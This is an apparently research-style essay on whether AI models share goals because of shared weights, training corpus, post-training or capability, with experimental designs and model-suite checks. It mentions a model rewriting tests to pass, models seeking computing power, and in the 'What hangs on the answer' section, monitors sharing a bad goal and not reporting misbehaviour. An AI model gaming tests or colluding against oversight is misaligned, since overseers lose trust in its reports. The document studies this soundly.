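# Testing whether AI models share goals because they share weights or because they share training data

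## Why similar goals have several possible causes

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents run on adapted copies of the same few networks, because training a large network from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. Adapted copies of one network often behave alike, and people who study the risks of AI want to know whether they also pursue the same goals and, if so, why.

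The most obvious explanation for the copies' similar goals is that they contain nearly the same network. They might also have similar goals because the original network was trained on one body of text, because developers often used the same material to adapt the copies, or because the copies have similar abilities. The cause matters because each one would make a different set of AI systems resemble one another.

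### From random numbers to an agent

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, the corpus. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

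Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. They may then use preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with a label showing which is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. An RL environment is one such task together with its reward signal. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in a piece of software, with a point awarded if all the tests pass. Two models are siblings if they come from the same base model but were post-trained separately.

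A pretraining run is one complete pretraining, from initial weights to base model. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, usually the initial weights and the order of the training text. Repeating a run on the same corpus with a new seed produces a different network. The two networks may predict text equally well and still have little in common weight by weight. The hard question is whether they would also end up with the same goals after the same post-training.

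### Goals and expressed values

An expressed value is what a model says or picks when asked. A goal is what an agent steers toward across situations, even when it has to find a new way to get there. A model's expressed values can differ from its goals. For example, a model may always answer that cheating on a software test is wrong, yet rewrite the tests when a program it is working on keeps failing. This model expresses honesty as a value, but its goal is more likely to be passing the tests.

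*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) gives an example that shows why goals are difficult to observe. Suppose that people train AI systems to automate a factory, and the systems later become capable enough to build a robot army or break into computers for more processing power. Many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour on the original factory tasks, and they lead to different behaviour only once the systems have these new options. A test that stays close to the training tasks therefore cannot distinguish between these goals, and two models that behave alike on it may behave very differently elsewhere.

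Training a model to express particular values is also much easier than giving it the underlying goals. A few thousand examples of polite refusals can lead two models with quite different ancestry to refuse in the same words, so similar answers are weak evidence of similar goals. This limits what existing results can support, because the direct experiments so far have tested only refusal and simple preferences, in models with about one billion parameters (weights) or fewer. Nobody has yet run the equivalent comparison on the goals of capable agents.

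### The candidate causes

The inherited network can matter because post-training starts from the base model's weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term inductive bias for the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. These include the architecture (the network's layout) and the initial weights. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (Robert Kirk, 2023) describes how the initial weights could have this influence. The base model already contains many features, or internal detectors of patterns, that would help with the new task. Many combinations of these features do equally well on the fine-tuning data but lead to very different behavior on other inputs. Models trained from the same base model start with the same features, so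 they might settle on the same combination.

Models that share no weights could still develop similar goals from shared training data. That data contains many descriptions of how people act and, by now, of how AI systems act. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought on how present models may shape later ones, cites experiments in which models behaved badly after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. Post-training removed most of the effect, but not all. The essay also suggests that what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" could influence later models in the same way, which is plausible but more speculative.

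Similar goals could also come from shared post-training data or RL environments, and even a small shared dataset might be enough. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, discusses emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas. His leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing. If he is right, two companies that bought the same flawed dataset could both end up with models that play a changed character, whatever base models they started from.

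Developers also train new models on the output of old ones. Forethought describes how a company may keep the answers or reasoning that led to success in reinforcement learning and mix them into the next model's training data, sometimes as early as pretraining. The company selects this material because it solved problems, but it may carry values as well as skills. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model took on a teacher model's intentions even after the researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. It expects corrective data to change easily noticed behaviours, but expects abstract goals to be harder to change. One model's traits can therefore reach an unrelated network through data. If two models learned from the same teacher, an observer could wrongly attribute their similar traits to a common ancestor.

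The remaining possible cause is shared capability. Some intermediate goals, such as keeping access to computing power, help with almost any task, and models capable enough to infer this might converge on such goals regardless of ancestry. Capability can also create a false appearance of shared goals. Two strong models will agree on many test questions because both pick the plainly better answer, while a weak model picks at random. A careful study has to separate this agreement in competence from agreement about what to pursue.

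These causes may also work together. An environment might reward a certain goal only in networks whose corpus had predisposed them to it, in which case it would be a mistake to single out either the environment or the corpus as the cause.

### What hangs on the answer

Agents with the same goals have less to bargain over. They can hand work to one another without much checking, and each can often predict what another will do, without communicating, by working out what it would do itself. This is useful when the goals are good, but it weakens several safeguards when they are bad. A company may use one model to monitor another, and a monitor with the same bad goal has no reason to report misbehavior. A lone misaligned agent also has some reason to act early, before a rival with other goals acts or the developer replaces it, and people are more likely to catch early attempts. An agent that expects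 its peers and successors to share its goals has less reason to act early.

The cause determines how widely models share goals. If similar goals come from inherited weights, only models descended from the same base model will share them, and a company can protect itself by choosing a monitor with a different base. The descendants of one popular base model may still make up a large share of the agents in use. If the goals come from the training text, models from every developer who trains on similar text will share them, and a second supplier gives much less protection than it appears to. The natural remedy would then be to change that text. If the goals come from common environments or capabilities, unrelated models may also develop them. Developers can redesign environments, but it is much less clear what anyone could do about goals that come with capability itself.

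However, similar goals do not guarantee coordination. Some goals are indexical, which means they refer to the agent that has them. Two copies of one model that each want reward for themselves would describe their goals in the same words, but they are competitors. Humans are built very much alike and still fail to reach bargains that would benefit both sides. Similar goals are also not necessary for coordination, since agents with different goals can trade. Knowing what causes similar goals helps us judge how widely one condition for easy coordination holds, but it is far from enough to predict whether models will coordinate.

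### Why a comparison of two public models cannot decide

The following example uses invented numbers to show what goes wrong with the obvious experiment, which compares fine-tunes of a public base model with a fine-tune of another company's model.

Call the two base models A and B. A researcher post-trains A twice and B once, on the same data each time, which gives A1, A2 and B1. Each model then answers 100 questions that offer a choice between two options. A1 and A2 pick the same option on 90 questions, while A1 and B1 do so on 70. It is tempting to conclude that a shared network is worth 20 questions of agreement. But A and B differ in their corpora as well as their weights. Let *w* be the part of the gap that comes from sharing a network and *c* the part that comes from sharing a corpus, and assume for simplicity that the two parts add up. The experiment then gives one equation:

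*w* + *c* = 20

The network might account for all 20 questions or for none. Testing more questions and more fine-tunes of A and B would make the figure of 20 more precise, but it would not show how much of that figure is due to the network.

The researcher lacks a second base model, A′, pretrained on A's corpus with a new seed. If A′ were given the same post-training and the resulting model agreed with A1 on 84 questions, *w* would be 90 − 84 = 6 and *c* would be 84 − 70 = 14. Even then, *c* would include more than the effect of text, because two companies' models usually also differ in architecture, size and ability. A proper design needs several kinds of pair, chosen so that each comparison changes one thing.

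### Path dependence

The AI alignment literature discusses what to expect of A′ in terms of path dependence, the degree to which the outcome of training depends on accidents of the particular run. Hubinger set out two possibilities in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, arguing that researchers understand the inductive biases of machine learning too poorly to pick one. Hebbar and Hubinger then broke path dependence into claims that experiments could check, and stayed mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is.

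Under high path dependence, the final model depends strongly on which internal circuits form early in training. Those circuits vary from run to run, and later training builds on them without deleting them. A second run on the same corpus could therefore produce a base model with different dispositions, and the same post-training could turn those into different goals. Siblings would resemble each other much more than they resemble a model from the second run, so *w* would be large in the example.

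Under low path dependence, the order in which circuits form hardly matters. Training often replaces early, clumsy circuits with better ones, so different runs reach much the same result. A model from a second run would then resemble the first nearly as closely as a sibling does, and *w* would be close to zero. This would indicate that inherited weights are not the cause of the similarity, but it would not show that the training data is, because the two runs also share an architecture, a post-training procedure and a level of ability, any of which might explain it.

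Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how much final models vary when only the seed changes from how much they vary when the setup changes slightly, as when two companies follow broadly the same approach but differ in the details. A second run with a new seed shows only the first kind of variation, but the second kind is closer to the situation of competing developers.

Commenters under the post disagreed about what counts as path dependence. One expected basically none in most current architectures, since results replicate so well. Another described a toy network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide, in which a penalty on large weights for only the first 100 or so training steps led to a solution that persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. This commenter argued that almost every random start might lead to one outcome while a simple early intervention still leads to another. The reply was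 that this should not count as path dependence, because the path makes no difference over the ordinary randomness of training. They can both be right, since they use the term in different senses. Comparing seeds tests only the narrower sense, whether ordinary randomness changes the outcome, and leaves open whether a deliberate change early in pretraining would alter a model's goals.

Kirk made a different objection in the discussion under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. He doubted that one answer covers all of machine learning, and thought that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others are not. Hubinger agreed. This seems correct, so a result for refusal in a small model may not carry over to reinforcement learning in a large agent. Path dependence may also vary between properties of a single model. Another commenter guessed that it is low for a model's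 loss (its overall prediction error) and moderate to high for particular behaviours. If so, two runs with identical benchmark scores could still produce models with different goals.

Chance also affects post-training, so models that start from the same pretrained weights can still end up different. In 2023, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models. For some pairs the loss rose steeply along the line, a sign that the two models had settled into separate solutions. Kirk noted that this happened with BERT, an early language model, but not with RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining. He inferred that fine-tuning is path dependent when pretraining stops well short of convergence,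 the point at which further training changes little, and that the largest models of the time had stopped well short of it. He also expected smaller models with more training data, such as LLaMA, to give more consistent results. These were speculations that he says he wrote up in about two hours, and the evidence behind them comes from small models and simple tasks.

More recent work on path dependence also uses simple tasks. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, compares two routes to a solution on three tasks, including arithmetic with remainders and the recognition of handwritten digits. The network either improves steadily or generalises only after a long period of overtraining. As the title indicates, the route can change how a network encodes a feature without changing which features it has. Whether anything similar holds for goals is unknown.

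Kirk's reply also warns that a second run cannot prove that a training process is free of path dependence. Finding one behaviour on which two runs reliably differ is enough to show that the process is path dependent, but ruling this out would require showing that the two models are equivalent on basically all inputs, which no finite test can do.

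## Which models to compare, and what each difference means

The comparison of two public models lacked a same-corpus pair, meaning two models whose base models come from different pretraining runs on one corpus. A second pretraining run on one company's corpus provides such a pair. The researcher can then compare it with siblings, which share a trained network as well as a corpus, and with a different-corpus pair, whose base models come from different runs on different corpora.

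The two models in a pair can also have the same or different post-training, which makes six kinds of pair. The examples in the table use two corpora, X and Y, with two pretraining runs on X (X1 and X2) and one on Y (Y1). P and Q are two post-training procedures.

| Kind of pair | Example | Same trained network? | Same corpus? | Same post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | X1 with P, and X1 with P again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
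| Siblings | X1 with P, and X1 with Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same-corpus pair | X1 with P, and X2 with P | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same-corpus pair | X1 with P, and X2 with Q | No | Yes | No |
| Different-corpus pair | X1 with P, and Y1 with P | No | No | Yes |
| Different-corpus pair | X1 with P, and Y1 with Q | No | No | No |

"The same post-training" means the same examples, rewards and settings, but a different seed, which changes the order of the examples. With the same seed, the two models in the first row would be almost identical.

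Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest real experiment, a study of refusal titled *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models, three pretrained on each of 25 corpora, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They tested the 150 trained models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Their main comparisons use pairs with the same post-training, so they cover three of the six rows.

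### Three contrasts

To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same test items and records each model's score on every item. These scores form the model's profile. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their profiles, which is close to 1 if the items that score high for one model also score high for the other, and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated. Chang and colleagues scored a model on each prompt by the share of its 20 responses that were not refusals.

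Each contrast is a difference between two mean similarities:

- The run effect is the mean similarity of siblings minus the mean similarity of same-corpus pairs, all with the same post-training.
- The corpus effect is the mean similarity of same-corpus pairs minus the mean similarity of different-corpus pairs, again all with the same post-training.
- The post-training effect is the mean similarity of pairs with the same post-training minus that of pairs with different post-training, where the pairs are otherwise of one kind.

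To measure the run effect, the researcher must give both pretraining runs the same architecture, size, training settings, amount of text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into fragments). If the second run used a larger network, for example, the run effect would include the effect of size. Siblings always differ in their post-training seed, so the models in each same-corpus pair should differ in it too. Otherwise they would see the post-training examples in the same order, unlike siblings.

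The corpus effect needs the same precautions, and here a gap in ability can also be mistaken for a difference in goals, because a better corpus produces a more able model from the same amount of training. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web text for pretraining, trained a 400-million-parameter network five times on each of two differently cleaned corpora. Mean benchmark scores were 0.154 on the first corpus and 0.142 on the second, and every run on the first beat every run on the second. The researcher therefore has to measure ability separately and check whether the corpus effect remains among models of similar ability.

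Siblings give the cleanest estimate of the post-training effect, because both models start from the same weights. The two procedures should involve similar amounts of training. If P uses a million examples and Q uses a few hundred, differences between the models could reflect the amount of training as well as its content.

A correlation shows whether two models score high on the same items, but not whether their average scores are the same. If one model gives way to every jailbreak exactly half as often as another, their scores correlate perfectly. The average and the pattern across items can also have different causes. Chang and colleagues found that the corpus accounted for about half of the variation in how often models gave way, but had little influence on which prompts they gave way to. A study of goals should therefore examine both how often an agent pursues something, such as more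 computing power, and in which situations.

### The design as a statistical model

In this design, each pretraining run belongs to exactly one corpus, so statisticians say that runs are nested in corpora. Post-training is crossed with runs, because every base model receives every post-training procedure. The score of one model on one item is then a sum of eight terms:

score = *M* + *C* + *R* + *P* + *CP* + *RP* + *S* + *e*

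- *M* is the part of the score that all the models have in common on this item. Some choices are so obvious that almost every model makes the same one.
- *C* is what the corpus adds in every run on that corpus.
- *R* is what one particular run adds beyond its corpus.
- *P* is what the post-training procedure adds to any base model.
- *CP* is an interaction, the extra effect that a procedure has on all models from one corpus. For example, an RL environment might produce a desire for resources only in models that had read many stories about such a desire.
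- *RP* is the extra effect that a procedure has on one particular base model but not on other runs from the same corpus.
- *S* is the effect of chance during post-training, including the order of the examples.
- *e* is measurement error, which arises because the researcher sees only a limited number of answers.

The model has no interaction between corpus and run, because no run ever appears with a second corpus.

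If the terms vary from item to item independently of one another, and the scores are scaled so that the variances of the eight terms add up to 1, the expected correlation between two models is the sum of the variances of the terms they share. Siblings with the same post-training share everything except *S* and *e*. Same-corpus pairs with the same post-training also don't share *R* and *RP*, so the run effect equals the variance of *R* plus the variance of *RP*. Similarly, the corpus effect equals the variance of *C* plus the variance of *CP*. When the post-training differs, the run effect equals the variance of *R* alone, and the corpus effect equals the variance of *C* alone. A researcher who has all six kinds of pair can therefore calculate the variance of each interaction by subtraction.

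The similarities in the following table are invented.

| Kind of pair | Same post-training | Different post-training | Post-training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Same-corpus pairs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Different-corpus pairs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The run effect is 0.92 − 0.75 = 0.17. For pairs with different post-training, the same subtraction gives 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, which is the variance of *R*. The remaining 0.12 is the variance of *RP*. The corpus effect is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, of which *C* contributes 0.10 and *CP* contributes 0.05. Post-training adds 0.20 whatever the base model, and 0.40 is common to all the models. The siblings' correlation is 0.08 below 1 because of *S* and *e*.

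In this example, the network matters mostly because it affects how a model responds to post-training. A researcher who compared only models with different post-training would find a difference of 0.05 and miss most of the network's influence.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found something similar in very small networks. They pretrained 278 networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate a kind of angle it had not seen before. The fine-tuning examples used cities either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test combined cities from both groups. Before fine-tuning, every network performed at chance on the new task, and their final pretraining losses were within 5%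 of one another. After fine-tuning, their best accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. The experiment tested a skill rather than a goal, but differences in goals could also remain hidden until post-training.

Separating *S* from *e* requires measuring each model more than once. Research on human twins has the same difficulty, because the standard method combines measurement error with the effects of each twin's own experiences. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error from two brain scans of each person. The equivalent for language models is to sample a second set of answers from the same model.

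The size of every contrast also depends on *M*, because a correlation measures shared variation as a proportion of all variation. If a test contains many items on which all models agree, even unrelated models will correlate strongly, and the other effects can only be small. Chang and colleagues examined prompts that each combined a harmful request with a jailbreak template. The run effect more than doubled when they subtracted the estimated strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. A run effect of 0.17 on one test is therefore not directly comparable with 0.17 on another.

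### Reading the results

The next table gives the most natural explanation for each pattern of results. Some patterns depend on whether a contrast changes when the post-training differs.

| Pattern | Likely source of the similarity |
|---|---|
| Only the run effect is large | The particular trained network, beyond what its corpus gives to every run |
| Only the corpus effect is large | The corpus, which gives separate runs the same disposition |
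| Only the post-training effect is large | Post-training data or rewards that affect different base models in the same way |
| The run effect is large with the same post-training and disappears with different post-training | The way one network responds to one procedure |
| The corpus effect is large with the same post-training and disappears with different post-training | A disposition that the corpus makes possible and the post-training brings out |
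| Several effects are large and remain so when the post-training differs | A mixture, with the size of each contrast as a guide to its share |
| All effects are near zero and all pairs are very similar | Something common to all the models, such as architecture, ability, overlapping text or items that are too easy |
| All effects are near zero and even siblings differ | No common source, because chance in post-training or measurement error dominates, or the models have no stable trait to measure |

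A small corpus effect is particularly easy to misread, because its size depends on how different the corpora are. The 25 corpora in the refusal study differ in source, filtering and removal of repeated text. A small corpus effect there shows that these differences had little influence on which prompts worked, but not what would happen if one corpus contained thousands of stories about AI systems that deceive their developers and another contained none.

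### Why a large run effect does not make data unimportant

The table of pairs has no row for models that share a trained network but not a corpus, because any models that share a network (siblings) also share the corpus it was trained on. The run effect is the similarity of siblings minus the similarity of same-corpus pairs. This subtraction removes everything that a second run on the corpus would have reproduced, so the run effect measures only what one particular run adds.

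A goal can be present in the weights without contributing to the run effect. Suppose every run on a certain corpus produces a model that seeks computing power. Each model's weights contain whatever makes it seek computing power, but siblings are no more alike in this respect than same-corpus pairs. The run effect is therefore zero, and the corpus effect is large if other corpora do not produce the goal.

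A large run effect also does not show that data are unimportant, since training text can affect a model only by changing its weights. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method that tests the text's influence directly. The researcher takes a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through pretraining), changes selected batches of the text that comes next, and continues training. The original and altered runs have the same network up to that point, so if the researcher repeats the rest of the procedure exactly, any later difference in behaviour comes from the changed text, even though that difference is stored entirely in the weights.

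The corpus can also determine which outcomes are possible, while chance differences between runs determine which one occurs. In the main experiment by Yang and Park, the pretraining corpus included statements that linked cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. After fine-tuning, 62 of the 278 networks scored above the level that the researchers took as evidence of success on the combined test. When the corpus contained no such statements, none of 30 fine-tuning runs reached that level. Comparing the 278 networks with one another would not show this effect, because they all had the same corpus.

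Goals could work in the same way. Text about power-seeking AI systems might make it possible for models to acquire the goal of seeking power, but which base models acquire it might depend on chance. Siblings would then agree about power, while same-corpus pairs often would not. The run effect would be large, even though removing the text would remove the goal from every model.

The run effect also includes variation that doesn't come from the seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware. The resulting models resembled the original run's models only slightly more than models from a new seed did, because tiny differences in how processors calculate can build up during training. Yang and Park tried to trace their results to parts of the seed by combining the initial weights from ten runs with the data orders from the same ten runs. When the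 weights and the order came from different runs, neither predicted success. Each combination was run only once, so some of the variation may be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a run succeeds because of its initial weights alone.

### The comparison with human twins

Chang and colleagues call siblings "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins. Twin researchers try to estimate a trait's heritability, the proportion of its variation that goes with genetic variation. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their extra shared genes.

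The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* derives the usual calculation, known as Falconer's formula. Let *G* be the share of variation due to genes whose effects simply add up, and let *H* be the share due to the common home. The expected correlations are:

identical twins: *G* + *H*

fraternal twins: *G*/2 + *H*

The difference between the two correlations is half of *G*, so the formula doubles it. In the encyclopedia's example, the correlations for height are 0.95 and 0.55. Heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.80, the common home accounts for 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 comes from each twin's own experiences.

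The calculation for models needs no doubling. If the trained network contributes *N* beyond its corpus, and everything that siblings and same-corpus pairs both share contributes *K*, then siblings have an expected correlation of *N* + *K*. Same-corpus pairs come from independent pretraining runs and share no trained weights, so their expected correlation is *K*. The difference is *N*, so doubling the invented run effect of 0.17 would give twice the network's actual contribution.

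The undoubled difference has a meaning for humans as well. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, define heritability by comparing a person with an imaginary sibling. This sibling receives a fresh random draw of genes from the same parents but lives in exactly the same environment. If *Y*(*G*) is the person's trait and *Y*(*G*′) is the trait with the new genes, their measure is:

*ξ* = Var(*Y*(*G*) − *Y*(*G*′)) / (2 × Var(*Y*(*G*)))

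In a simple model without interactions between genes and environment, this is half of Falconer's figure, or the difference between the two twin correlations. The run effect is analogous, with the corpus in place of the parents and the base model in place of the genes. It measures how different a model would have been if its developer had repeated the pretraining on the same corpus and then applied the same post-training. The definition also counts interactions between genes and environment as part of heritability, just as the run effect includes *R* and *RP*.

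Nobody can observe the same person with two sets of genes, so Lei and colleagues can generally give only upper and lower limits for their measure. AI researchers can come much closer to that comparison, because they can repeat pretraining and then apply the same post-training examples in the same order. They also have enough kinds of model pairs to estimate the interactions. By contrast, the classical twin method has three equations for four unknowns, as Raghav and colleagues explain, so researchers have to assume that one of the four is negligible.

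Twin researchers cannot decide who grows up where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tall, athletic people, who may receive more basketball training, so a calculation can wrongly credit their genes with the effects of practice. Comparisons of public AI models have the same problem, because the company that pretrains a base model usually also chooses its post-training. Researchers can avoid this in their own experiments by applying every post-training procedure to every base model.

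The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that dividing up variation does not reveal causes. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Likewise, we cannot use a run effect to work out what fraction of one agent's goal came from its network. Lewontin preferred a table showing the trait that each set of genes produces in each environment, which he considered impossible to obtain for complex human traits. A study that crosses base models with post-training produces such a table for AI models, so researchers should publish the results for each combination as well as the three contrasts.

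Lewontin also stressed that the shares depend on the population studied. Yang and Park chose seven of their pretrained networks to cover the full range from poor to excellent, fine-tuned each one 14 times, and found that the pretraining run explained about 90% of the variation in the results. In a random sample of 43 networks, the figure was 74%. A trait can also be easy to change even when the share is large. Lewontin noted that a trait with a heritability of 1 can still change completely when the environment does. Two siblings might have the same bad goal because they come from the same network, and a new post-training procedure might still remove it from both.

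The researcher must also decide whether the results concern only the post-training procedures in the study or a wider range. Lei and colleagues show how this choice changes heritability in plant breeding, where breeders average each variety's yield over several growing environments. If these environments are the only ones of interest, the interactions between variety and environment cancel out in the average by definition. If they are a sample from many, the interactions remain, and some of the apparent difference between varieties depends on which environments the breeders happened to use. Similarly, a base model's average result over three post-training procedures can describe those three precisely but still be a poor guide to what the model would do after a fourth.

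## Obtaining independently pretrained models and checking that they are independent

Measuring the run effect requires at least two pretraining runs on the same corpus. Pretraining is expensive, so most studies rely on public suites, which are families of models built to differ only in planned ways. One of the main suites included models that did not differ as their labels indicated.

### Public suites with repeated runs

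MultiBERTs, an early suite, consists of 25 runs of BERT, a model designed to analyse text rather than continue it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a more suitable suite, based on Pythia, a family of models that continue text. It adds nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten runs per size. All the runs use the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The ten runs at each size form 45 same-corpus pairs, but the suite has no second corpus, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of changing the corpus.

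Training runs of the same model size reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. These were base models, so pairs trained on the same corpus already differ before any post-training.

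Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy on some benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. At least one of them appears in 17 of the 45 possible pairs of runs. Models derived from the same damaged run would probably share damage that models from healthy runs lack, so outliers can inflate the run effect. A researcher should decide whether to include outlier runs before seeing any results.

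Chang and colleagues' refusal study used the model suite from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). The suite combines 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds, giving 1,050 models. Only the largest models have three complete runs per corpus, each on about 100 billion tokens. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned training. Studies that use those runs need to compare all three at the same point in training, or the run effect will include the effect of extra training. Three runs give only three same-corpus pairs of base models per corpus, but DataDecide can supply every kind of pair the design needs. Chang and colleagues also published the weights of the models they post-trained, so other researchers can study those siblings without training anything.

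Repeated runs of larger models exist, but they are not public. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter network with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Each run trained on 210 billion tokens and saved 21 checkpoints. The runs used the same corpus, settings and data-loading procedure, and differed only in the seed for the initial weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

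*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses Delphi, a newer suite, alongside Pythia and DataDecide as families of models that differ only in their seed. It measures how much the models in each family disagree about the next token by how much the prediction error falls when their predictions are averaged. Disagreement declined slowly with size. The fitted curves imply that a model with ten times as many parameters would show 27% to 37% less disagreement, depending on the family. Run effects measured in small models may therefore somewhat overestimate those in larger ones. But this measure covers only next-token prediction, and differences in goals could follow another trend.

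### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

In DataDecide and the main PolyPythias runs, one seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Some training programs also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Chang and colleagues disabled dropout in their own pretraining runs, so the seed controlled only the initial weights and the data order.

Changing the data order can also change the training examples. PolyPythias runs with different seeds read the same documents split into different sequences, because the program shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore changes each document's neighbours and where the program cuts it.

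Repeating a seed does not reproduce the same model, because small differences in calculation build up during training. Processors store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. During training, graphics processors (GPUs) add up huge quantities of numbers, and the order can vary with the number of GPUs or even between runs on the same machines. This variation is called GPU nondeterminism.

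A seed controls both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so separating their effects requires runs that share one but not the other. The ten 7-billion-parameter runs vary the initial weights and presumably keep the data order fixed, since they share a data-loading procedure. Chang and colleagues trained two partial reruns at 1 billion parameters, each with the initial weights of one DataDecide run and the data order of another. They confirmed that the initial weights matched the originals bit for bit.

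DataDecide models trained on different corpora can also share the same initial weights, so they may not be fully independent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a study of how preferences pass between models through training data, uses pairs of this kind. A researcher can compare pairs that start from the same weights with pairs that do not, to see whether shared initial weights affect the result.

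### The labelling fault in PolyPythias

PolyPythias also includes extra 160-million-parameter models intended to vary initial weights and data order separately. Tang and colleagues checked these models before using them and found that several did not match their descriptions. The table compares each group with the original Pythia model of that size.

| Group | What the label indicates | What the checkpoints show |
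|---|---|---|
| Full-seed (part of the 45 main runs) | New initial weights and new data order | New initial weights, in the three runs they checked |
| Data-seed | Same initial weights, with the data orders of the full-seed runs | Same initial weights, but data orders that match neither the full-seed runs nor the original |
| Weight-seed | New initial weights, same data order | The original's weights from step 1, same data order |

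The fault in the weight-seed models is easy to miss because their step-0 checkpoints look correct. The network has 148 blocks of weights, of which 50 start out random. At step 0, these 50 blocks differed from the original's by about √2 times their own size, as expected for independent random weights. Two independent random weight vectors with many entries and the same length *L* are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about √(*L*² + *L*²) = √2 × *L*. But at step 1, the weights were exactly those of the original model. The first training step has a learning rate of zero, so it should not change any weights. Something else must have replaced them.

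Tang and colleagues then confirmed that the finished models descended from the replacement weights, using rows of the network that correspond to no real token. These rows receive no signal from the text and only shrink during training, so they keep their original direction. In all three weight-seed models, the final rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the rows at step 1.

To check whether two models were trained on data in the same order, the researchers compared the sets of tokens that had not yet appeared in each model's training. Each token has its own row of input weights, which changes once the token appears. After a few steps, only rare tokens still have unchanged rows, and the set of these tokens depends on the data used so far. The researchers divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. If each set has 100 tokens and the sets share 50, the result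 is 50/150, or about 0.33. Models with the same data order should have a result of 1.

The weight-seed models were not exact copies of the original either. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps a running record of past adjustments, and in these models that record still included a first calculation based on the discarded weights. The finished models were about as far from the original as models with the same initial weights but a different data order.

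This fault would undermine an experiment on the effect of data order. If a weight-seed model resembled the original, a researcher would attribute the resemblance to their shared data order, although the two models also shared initial weights. Tang and colleagues therefore trained two replacements with new initial weights, and retrained the original model twice to compare models on the same hardware.

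The retraining revealed another hidden difference. One retrained copy of the original used a newer version of the training program and developed differently from the other models. The older version reaches its lowest learning rate around step 115,000 of 143,000 and stays there, while the newer version keeps lowering the rate until the end. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is about 6% higher in the newer version. Comparing the nominal settings would not have revealed this difference, because they were the same.

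A researcher should therefore compare the random weights at step 0, step 1 and a few later checkpoints, since comparing them only at step 0 is not enough. This comparison should ignore the blocks that always start with fixed values. The researcher can then check whether the data orders match by comparing which tokens each run has not yet read at the early checkpoints. The researcher should also record the version of the training program and plot the learning rate it actually used. These checks require early checkpoints, and PolyPythias provides 154 checkpoints per run, starting at step 0.

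### Testing finished weights for common ancestry

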